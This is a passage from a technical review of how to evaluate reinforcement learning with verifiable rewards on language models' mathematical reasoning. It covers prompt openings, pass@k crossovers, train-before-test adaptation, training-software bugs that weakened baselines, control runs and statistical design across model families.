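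This explains why each model needs its own opening. The prompt matters too. Olmo's prompt ends without a full stop, so the model's most likely continuations begin with one. Under the same prompt, the search chose a different opening for Qwen3-14B, ending in "To", which raised its MATH-500 score from 55.3% to 71.6%. None of the openings the researchers tried raised Llama-3.1-8B's score much above zero, and 94% of its responses without an opening contained no answer the extractor could find. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out its solutions, gained at most 3 points.

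Extra length alone does not explain the gain from the chosen opening, though it may contribute. With the opening, Olmo's average response grew from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700. Ten openings made partly or wholly of random tokens also lengthened the responses, but they scored between 27% and 47%, compared with 41.5% for no opening. When the researchers cut the saved responses off at various lengths and scored them again, the chosen opening was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upward.

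Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. In a 300-step run on Olmo, the probability of the chosen opening rose from 14% to 65%. Most of the gain on MATH-500 depended on how the response began. The base model scored 77.7% when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model scored 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings, only 2 points above the base model alone.

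The opening matters less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems from four years. The base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. Starting the base model's responses with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training. Using the trained model's later choices after the same opening added another 5.2 points. "Alright" may not be the best opening for this model, because Wang and colleagues' search selected "To determine" for Qwen3-4B with a boxed prompt. The later choices are hard to imitate by rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at certain kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%.

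### Where the pass@k curves cross

Another way to elicit more from a base model is to give it more attempts. Yue and colleagues looked for new reasoning ability by comparing models at large k, where k is the number of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k increased. They concluded that RLVR mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

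*What RL Brings to Reasoning* reports the same pattern for two Qwen3 models on the 120 AIME problems, with 512 responses per problem:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 27.3 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
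| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 42.6 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

Both pairs of curves cross between 128 and 256 attempts. At 256 attempts, the 4B base model leads by only 0.24 points, about a third of one problem, and the 8B base model leads by about two problems. These results show that the base models caught up, but their leads are too small to show that they moved ahead.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tests whether such crossings are larger than chance would produce. Yang draws one confidence band around the whole difference curve (trained minus base). Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same responses. A crossing counts as established only if the entire band lies above zero at some k and below zero at some larger k. The table gives differences in percentage points.

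| Trained model | Token limit | Questions | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Curves cross at k | Established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 8k | 1,000 | +19.1 | +0.5 | No crossing | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16k | 1,000 | +8.3 | −1.1 | 27 | No |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 32k | 1,000 | +7.6 | −1.5 | 15 | Yes |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 32k | 1,060 new | +7.6 | −2.0 | 22 | Yes |
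| ProRL-1.5B | 32k | 1,060 new | +11.4 | −2.1 | 25 | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 32k | 1,060 new | +5.3 | +0.8 | No crossing | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 32k | 1,060 new | +3.7 | −0.1 | 15 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-7B | 8k | 1,000 | +14.5 | −2.5 | 25 | Narrowly |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, Qwen2.5-14B | 8k | 1,000 | +14.3 | −1.7 | 34 | No |

The largest k is 64, 128 or 256, depending on the row. Yue and colleagues used the two SimpleRL-Zoo models in the table and two others from that project as evidence. All four curves cross, but only the Qwen2.5-7B crossing passes the test, and it no longer passes after Yang corrects for testing several models. So the strongest confirmation of a crossing comes from two 1.5B models that Yue and colleagues did not use, while two 7B models show no established loss.

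Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of GRPO and tested them with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, though the test established this crossing for only one of them. By 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model. A copy of the same model trained on written solutions stayed ahead throughout and finished with 24 more problems solved than the base model. Training can therefore raise coverage at large k above the base model's.

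### What moves the crossing

The DeepScaleR rows differ mainly in the token limit. At 8,000 tokens, the limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of the trained model's. At 32,000 tokens, these shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%. The tight limit therefore hid the base model's advantage at large k. A tight limit can also favor the base model. Yang found that a limit of 2,000 tokens on programming problems affected the trained models more, and they fell below the base model at every k tested.

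The prompt can also change which model scores higher. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues measured a pass@16 of 37.9% for the Qwen3-14B base model and 57.5% for its trained version. With the "Alright" opening, the base model reached 61.5% and the trained model 60.3%, a difference of less than half a question. On AIME 2025, the trained model scored higher when both had the opening, 51.8% to 43.2%. Each test has only 30 questions, so neither result is enough to tell which model can solve more.

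A simple count shows why the number of questions matters so much. When k equals the number of responses sampled per question,

**difference in pass@k = (questions only the trained model solved − questions only the base model solved) / all questions**

For DeepScaleR on the 1,060 new problems, training gained about 12 questions and lost 33, a net loss of 2.0 points. At the same rates, a 30-question test would show about one loss and a third of a gain. Sampling more responses per question does little to make up for having so few questions. In Yang's simulations of DeepScaleR at the 16,000-token limit, about a million responses spread over 4,000 questions gave an 88% chance of detecting that the trained model falls behind, compared with 49% when the same number was spread over 1,000 questions.

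The base model behind ProRL solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) had proposed that training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure. Truncation and answer extraction do not explain the questions that DeepScaleR and ProRL lost, because over 99% of responses to those questions still ended normally with a boxed answer, and more than half gave the same wrong one.

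*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, given enough attempts per problem, the base model must overtake any model whose pass@1 has improved through RLVR. The proof relies on two assumptions. The first implies that training makes some problem harder for the model, and the second implies that this is the problem it was already least likely to solve. The proof does not limit how many attempts the base model may need, and it does not apply to runs that break either assumption, so it cannot replace measurement.

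In some measurements, reinforcement learning raises pass@k even when k is large. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics. Pass@1 usually rose on mathematical tests while pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0% and more than doubled pass@1, to 9.9%. Bansal and colleagues, who ran GRPO from successive pretraining checkpoints, found that pass@32 on GSM8K rose along with pass@1, and fell only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked solutions. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the starting model overtakes the trained one at larger k.

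Higher pass@k after training does not prove a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it a pass@1024 of about 10%. If training raises the success rate to one in 1,000, pass@1024 rises to 64%, even though the base model could already solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared solution strategies and found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's responses used one that was absent from 16 base responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are a small sample, since a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be absent from all 16 in 44% of such samples.

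### Adapting every model before testing

Researchers can train all the models on the task before comparing them, instead of searching for a good prompt for each one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed doing this with supervised fine-tuning in 2025 and called it "train-before-test". The choice of training data changed one model's MATH-500 score by over 16 points. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replace the fine-tuning with two stages of reinforcement learning. They first train each model on one example, then use test-time reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, treating the model's most common answer to each question as correct.

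In published results, several fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel adapted every model, the average gap nearly disappeared. The next table shows MATH-500 results for a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra pretraining on mathematics.

| Model | Published score | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| After reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) | 50.0 | 46.3 |
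| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The gap shrank by 44 points, 40 because the base model's score rose and 4 because the trained model's score fell. Some of the change may come from differences in protocol, because the scores in the first column come from other papers. After adaptation, DeepSeek's distilled models still consistently outscored the Qwen base models, which suggests that the distilled models had learned something the adaptation could not provide.

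Adaptation also made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This would be expected if unfamiliar formats had been distorting the original rankings.

The main objection is that the adaptation is itself reinforcement learning. In the reasoning experiments, the second stage used 38,400 responses over 300 steps, with 32 responses to each of four questions per step. Other researchers introduced both stages as ways to improve reasoning. An adapted base model is therefore no longer untrained, and its score does not measure what the original weights could do with a better prompt.

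Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by adapting models on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so the models did not just learn answers to particular questions. But a model that had learned to reason better would also pass this check. The adaptation can also change more than format. When Qwen2.5-1.5B went through only the second stage on a medical benchmark, it diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

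The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that, for these Qwen models, several published training recipes, some with thousands of labelled problems, added little to what one labelled question and majority voting could achieve. Adapting the models also takes longer than testing them directly. For a 0.6B model on GSM8K, it took 6.6 times as long, and the supervised version took 32 times as long.

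### "A prompt can match it, so training taught nothing"

If two tokens raise Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, a trained model's score of 75% is not evidence of an ability the base model lacked. However, similar averages don't show that training taught the model nothing, because the two models may solve different questions and the benchmark covers only part of what the trained model does.

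Training can make a model more reliable. A trained model starts its responses well without a supplied opening, so ordinary users get more correct answers. This benefit may not extend beyond the training prompt. Wang and colleagues found that a trained Olmo-3-32B model scored 89.7% on MATH-500 under the prompt used in training, but 54.3% under another. Adding an opening to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. Openings also do not always carry over to new tasks. On the programming test HumanEval, Qwen3-14B scored 86.3% originally, 82.6% with its opening, and 88.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

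Where a good opening exists, finding it also takes much less compute than training. Testing 20 openings on 30 problems with 16 responses each takes 9,600 responses, whereas a 300-step training run at 512 responses per step takes 153,600. Repeated sampling can substitute for an opening, but it uses more tokens. Without an opening, Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with one. Pass@256 also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer. The Qwen3-4B base model solves 62% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, but a user who cannot check the answers gains little from that.

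Harder tasks leave the most room for training to help. The opening closed only about half of Olmo's gap on AIME 2024 and about a third of Qwen3-4B's gap on four years of AIME. Even on MATH-500, the Allen Institute's fully trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 92.1% and 96.5% without an opening. These models went through several kinds of training, so their lead over the base model's 78% cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

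The opposite inference, that training must have added an ability because no prompt matched the trained model's score, is also weak. Wang and colleagues ran GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, on Olmo-3-7B with access to correct answers. The opening it found scored 67.0% on MATH-500, 8 points below the trained model's 75.0%. A researcher who stopped there might have credited the gap to new ability, but the search without answer keys found an opening that scored 77.9%.

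## Designing a comparison across several model families

Researchers can avoid most of the errors described so far by making a few decisions before training starts and applying them to every model in the study. Suppose a team has developed a new RLVR method and wants to claim that it improves mathematical reasoning in language models generally. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim and the models it covers, for example "this method beats ordinary GRPO on base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters". A claim about Qwen2.5 alone would need far fewer runs.
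2. Choose families whose developers pretrained them separately on different text. Include at least one with public training data, such as OLMo, so that anyone can search the data for the test questions. Use models at the same stage, either all base or all instruction-tuned.
3. Test each starting model with several prompts and two extractors. Record its scores, how often each extractor finds an answer, and how often the model finishes within the token limit.
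4. Fix the number of training steps, the rule for choosing the reported checkpoint, the benchmarks and the formula for averaging them.
5. Train every model with the new method and with ordinary GRPO on true labels. Add control runs with a format-only reward and a random reward, and use the same seeds throughout.
6. Include test questions that are newer than every model in the study. AIME 2025 qualifies for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but a study that adds a 2026 model needs a later set.
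7. Publish every response and its score.

The tests in step 3 take little compute because they need no training, and they can expose a problem that would spoil the later steps. In one of Yang's comparisons, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model failed to finish 78% of its responses, which kept the trained version ahead at every k up to 128. *DataFlex-RL*, which compared methods for choosing training questions, used evaluation software that did not support some mathematics tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored them as zero without reporting an error. The resulting averages of 14 to 16 points could easily be mistaken for those of a weak model. With the fault corrected, the model averaged 21.1 after ordinary GRPO.

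The averaging formula in step 4 can decide which method wins. *DataFlex-RL* ranked nine trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. One ranking averaged five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and the other gave mathematics, logic and science equal weight. The two rankings had different winners and a correlation of −0.33. A team that saw the results before choosing a formula could pick the one that favoured its own method.

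Publishing a plan in advance makes design choices visible. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), an experiment on reward programs that accept wrong code, followed a preregistered plan. Its public files include the amendments to the plan and a record of what failed.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

The hardest decision is whether to test every model with identical settings or with the settings that suit it best, and either choice can be unfair.

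Using identical settings prevents researchers from favouring a model by tuning it more than the others. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, gave seven models from the Gemma, Phi and Qwen families the same prompts and extraction rules on four benchmarks. Some of Phi-4-Reasoning's apparent failures in mathematics were responses in which the extractor could not find a final answer. These are real failures for someone who has to use that extractor, but they are weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability. The ranking of the models also changed with the prompt, so the choice of a shared prompt partly determines which model ranks first.

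A flaw in a test can favor some models even when every model takes the same test. Manik and Wang found that in their original copy of TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the correct answer was option A in all 500 questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100% on that copy and 23.8% after they shuffled the options. Any model biased toward the first option therefore had an advantage. Evaluation software can also affect models unequally. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models on AIME 2024 in two evaluation programs. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% in both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. The gap between the models doubled, although part of this may be chance, since each score averages only three seeds.

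Giving each model its best settings avoids these problems, but the result then depends on how thoroughly the team searched for those settings. If the team tries twenty prompts on the trained model and two on the starting model, it will probably find a better prompt for the trained one. The team also knows its own method better than the alternatives, and may have spent months tuning it before starting to count trials.

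Reporting both comparisons shows how much the choice matters. In this invented example, the two families seem to respond very differently to training when they share a prompt:

| Family | Before, shared prompt | After, shared prompt | Gain | Before, best prompt | After, best prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 62 | +22 | 58 | 64 | +6 |
| B | 35 | 42 | +7 | 37 | 44 | +7 |

With the best prompts, the gains are nearly equal, so most of family A's 22-point gain came from adapting to the shared prompt. Someone who has to use that prompt still gets the full gain. Researchers should therefore use the shared settings to test claims about performance in a particular system, and the best settings to test claims about mathematical ability.

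Equal tuning effort means that the starting model, the trained model and any competing method all get the same number of trials, over the same range of settings, on the same validation questions. The trials should include the settings recommended by a model's developer or a method's inventors, to partly offset the team's greater experience with its own method. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, which predates this literature, lists most of what authors should report for readers to judge this: the range of settings they considered, how they chose among them, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs.

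### Faulty versions of competing methods

When a team claims its method beats an existing one, the baseline is a model trained with the existing method. Mistakes in that training can lower the baseline's score, just as a bad prompt can lower an untrained model's score.

Reasoning models are usually trained in two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions and then reinforcement learning. Several teams have proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two in a single stage, and reported better results than with two-stage training. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs.

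The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit in memory. Training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, calculates a correction to the model's weights from each piece, and then applies the sum of the corrections. When DeepSpeed kept part of this process in main memory to save space on the graphics processor, it passed on only the correction from the first piece, so the model learned nothing from the rest of the batch. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and produced no error message.

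The smaller bug was in OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed. OpenRLHF averaged the error within each piece and then averaged those averages, even though the pieces contained different numbers of tokens. All tokens should count equally, but if one piece has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as each token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed in turn, and also with verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. They averaged the scores over six benchmarks and three training seeds.

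| Software for supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4 |
| Both bugs fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the scores of the models they were competing against.

Unequal tuning had a similar effect in a comparison without the bugs. The SRFT paper, which introduced one of the mixed-policy methods, fine-tuned its baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than other papers used and a larger batch. When Limozin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, the baseline scored 48.3 with SRFT's settings and 53.8 with the other papers' settings. The higher score reduced SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

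With correct software and good settings, the two-stage recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 43.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.5% for the best competitor. Qwen still averaged 55.6% with only 50 steps of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, instead of the usual 500.

These comparisons are not perfectly even either. Most of the competitors' scores come from their own papers. When Limozin and colleagues retrained two of the methods, with one seed each, both scored lower on Qwen than their original papers reported, by 3.8 points for LUFFY. On Llama, Limozin and colleagues used the full Qwen prompt, which earlier teams had avoided because the untrained model could not follow it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow that prompt before reinforcement learning starts,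 but the mixed-policy methods have no such stage, so the shared prompt may have lowered their scores. The prompt can't explain most of the gap, because three of the methods scored no higher than 21.5% in their own papers with a simpler prompt. SRFT also kept a 2.6-point lead on three benchmarks outside mathematics. Nobody has tested whether mixed-policy training would help after proper fine-tuning.

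Researchers should train the competing method in two independently written frameworks before comparing anything with it. Besides final scores, they can compare gradient norms, which measure how large each correction is. Under the DeepSpeed bug, the reported norms were well below those in verl, and this was visible long before anyone ran a benchmark.

### What the controls measure

Each control run in step 5 accounts for a different part of the gain. The format-only run shows how much a model improves by learning to present its answers. The random-reward run shows how the model changes when it goes through the full training procedure with rewards that carry no information about which answers are right. The true-label run shows how much the model improves with ordinary RLVR. A new method has to beat that result to be worth using, unless its advantage is that it needs no labels.

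Haoze Wu and colleagues ran all three with both of their models, and subtracting the control scores considerably changes the measured gains. The table shows how much the MATH-500 score after training with correct rewards exceeded each reference point.

| Reference point | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Format-only run | +15.7 | +7.1 |
| Random-reward run | +13.5 | +11.8 |

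Qwen gained five times as much as Llama over the starting model, but the two gained almost the same amount over the random-reward run, because random rewards raised Qwen's score by 16.7 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7. The information in the rewards may therefore have been about equally useful to both models. Rewarding the majority answer, which needs no labels, also produced similar gains over random rewards, 11.9 points for Qwen and 10.9 for Llama.

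This is one comparison on one benchmark, and the random-reward runs could easily have scored several points higher or lower with other seeds. It still shows why every family needs its own controls, since a random-reward run on Llama would have been a poor guide to the effect of random rewards on Qwen.

The controls need the same questions, prompt, token limit and number of steps as the main run. A shorter control could miss slow effects, such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's delayed gains from random rewards.

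### Why the family is the unit for a general claim

Suppose the new method beats ordinary GRPO by 12, 9, 1, 0 and −2 points in five families. The mean is 4.0 points and the standard deviation is 6.1, so the standard error of the mean is 6.1/√5, or 2.7. With only five families, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the mean, from about −3.6 to 11.6 points. This interval includes zero, so the results are compatible with no average benefit.

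More test questions or seeds would do little to reduce the uncertainty about untested families, which comes from how much the five gains differ. If the team measured each gain with a standard error of only 0.5 points, the average for these five families would have a standard error of about 0.2. But a claim about language models in general also covers families the team did not test, and an interval for the gain in a single new family would run from about −15 to 23 points.

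Suppose that another team tests three sizes of one family and finds gains of 12, 11 and 10 points. The mean is 11.0, and the same calculation gives an interval from 8.5 to 13.5. These results are evidence only about sizes of that family, even though they look much stronger. The family could be like the first one in the five-family study, where the method adds 12 points, so the team has to test the other families to learn how the method would do in them.

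In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) traces how NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has expanded its questions to authors about error bars, and calls the trend "statistics creep". Since 2024, the conference has also asked authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. This is the right question for a general claim about a training method, because error bars for seeds, questions and model families can differ tenfold on the same results.

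The method seems to work well in two families and to do almost nothing in the other three, so no family has a gain near the mean of 4. If the mean and the spread stayed the same, the team would need 12 families before the interval excluded zero. It is more realistic to claim only that the method helped two of the five families substantially, and the team should look for what those two have in common. The interval also assumes that the five families are a random sample of all families, which they never are, because researchers choose models that are popular and free to download.

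### Reporting how the effect differs between families

An interaction between method and family is a difference between two differences:

**interaction = (new method − GRPO in family A) − (new method − GRPO in family B)**

Researchers often skip this calculation and compare significance instead. They find a significant gain in Qwen and a non-significant one in Llama, and conclude that the method works only on Qwen. But a gain of 3 points with an interval from 1 to 5 and a gain of 2 points with an interval from −1 to 5 are almost the same result.

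*DataFlex-RL* trained each method with 12 matched seeds on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method keeps only the questions that the model solves in two or three of its five attempts. Compared with keeping every question, this method changed the average score by +0.08 points for Qwen (interval −0.67 to 0.82) and by −1.09 for Llama (−2.84 to 0.65). The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is 1.17 points, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.0. The effects have opposite signs, but the results do not establish that the two families respond differently.

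With more than two families, a mixed-effects model can estimate the average effect and its spread together. In the notation of the statistical language R, a suitable model is

`correct ~ method + (1 + method | family) + (1 | question) + (1 | run)`

The first term is the method's average effect. The second gives each family its own starting level and its own deviation from the average effect. The last two account for differences in question difficulty and chance variation between training runs. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, uses the same structure to let the benefit of model size vary by family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) adds a term for family so that many checkpoints from one developer are not treated as independent observations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that a term for groups of related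 questions cannot replace a term for each question, because only the term for each question preserves the pairing that makes comparisons precise.

With five families, any estimate of how much the effect varies between them is rough, so the team should also report each family's effect. It should state the scale, because a difference between families can appear on one scale and vanish on another. If accuracy rises from 10% to 20% in one family and from 50% to 69% in another, the gains are 10 and 19 points, but the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of 2.25 in both. A statistical model that uses odds, as in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, would show no difference between the two families.

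### Releasing results question by question

Researchers who have a file of a model's responses can pair results, re-extract answers and check for truncated responses, which they cannot do with only an average score. The dispute over the seven papers' starting scores dragged on because nobody outside the original teams could rescore the trained models' answers. Lyu published the frozen test questions, the scoring code and a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the 264 files of responses. The fingerprints let anyone confirm that a file has not changed since the analysis, and rescoring the responses takes only a laptop.

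A common format makes such files easier to reuse. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public repository for evaluation results. Each record identifies the model, who ran the test, the generation settings and what the score means. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of assuming a default. An optional second file holds the prompt, response and score for each question. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results. It keeps conflicting scores side by side, such as the 63.7% and 48.8% that different evaluation programs gave LLaMA 65B on MMLU.

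The release for a study of several families should also include the failed runs, the settings tried for each model during tuning, and the extraction rates from step 3. Tu and colleagues would also include how often each model declines to answer, because training can change that more than it changes accuracy. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On the questions both attempted, accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.0%.

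The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires a reproducibility checklist with every paper, requests training and evaluation code, and lists "Negative Results" as a contribution type. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* creates a track for replications, including failed ones and tests of whether published claims generalize. These rules cover all of machine learning and don't specify how many model families a study should include.

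### Cost

One objection to this design is that few teams can afford the computing. Four kinds of run in five families, with three seeds each, require 60 training runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found repeated training runs in only 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents and related systems. NeurIPS's *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist* accepts the cost of computing as a reason for leaving out error bars.

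Teams can often spend the same budget better, though. Suppose that a method's true effect varies between families with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that repeated runs in one family vary with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average effect is then √((6² + 2²/seeds)/families). For 15 measurements of the effect, it is:

| Families | Seeds in each | Standard error, in points |
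|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.6 |

A team that ran 15 seeds on one model family would calculate a standard error of 0.5, but this would understate the uncertainty of a general claim because it leaves out differences between families. When families differ widely, it is better to spread the runs over more of them. The team would still need more than one seed per family to tell a real difference between families from a lucky run.

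Seeds matter more when the effects are small and similar across families. In *DataFlex-RL*'s main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, one response-selection method ranked first after three seeds but fell below the baseline after 12. None of the eight selection and weighting methods tested clearly beat uniform sampling. The experiment used 156 runs on this one model, which would be enough to cover the four kinds of training, with three seeds each, in 13 families.

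A team that can afford to train models from only one family can still limit its claim to that family, test the starting models of other families, and publish its code so that others can run the remaining experiments.

### Families that cannot learn the task

Another objection, which has some merit, is that a weak model will fail to learn whatever the method, so including it penalizes good methods. GRPO learns nothing from a question if all 16 responses are wrong. A model that solves a question 20% of the time will get at least one of 16 responses right in 97% of groups, while a model that solves it 1% of the time will do so in only 15%. Two such models trained on the same questions for the same number of steps therefore have very different amounts to learn from. Haoze Wu and colleagues had this problem with logic puzzles and had to change their sampling procedure because early batches sometimes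 contained no usable questions.

More training does not always make up for a poor starting model. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, RLVR can get permanently stuck when it starts from such a model. This happens when wrong reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by luck. If the model seldom chooses the correct approach at first, training can reinforce the wrong one.

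The team can set an entry requirement before training, for example that a model solves at least a fifth of the training questions at least once in 16 attempts. It should measure this with a suitable prompt and a lenient answer extractor, because a model may solve a question but fail to box its answer. The paper should still list families that fall short, marked as untested, and limit its claim to models that meet the requirement. Alternatively, the team can match the difficulty of the questions to each family's ability, as SimpleRL-Zoo did, and report this as part of the best-settings comparison.

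Excluding a family after seeing its result can inflate the mean gain. In the invented example, dropping the families with gains of 0 and −2 because they "could not learn the task" would raise the mean from 4.0 points to 7.3.

### Studies of mechanism in one family

Some questions are better studied in a single family. Wang and colleagues showed why the word "Okay" improves Olmo's answers by editing its public training data and repeating part of its training. They could not have done this with Qwen or Llama, and adding those models would not have made the Olmo experiment more convincing. Explaining how one model works requires careful interventions on that model. One good counterexample from a single family can also refute a universal claim.

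A study of one model family is misleading only when its title or abstract omits the model's name. A correct explanation of its results should also predict which other families will behave the same way, and testing that prediction can take little compute. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested openings on Qwen and Llama models without any training.
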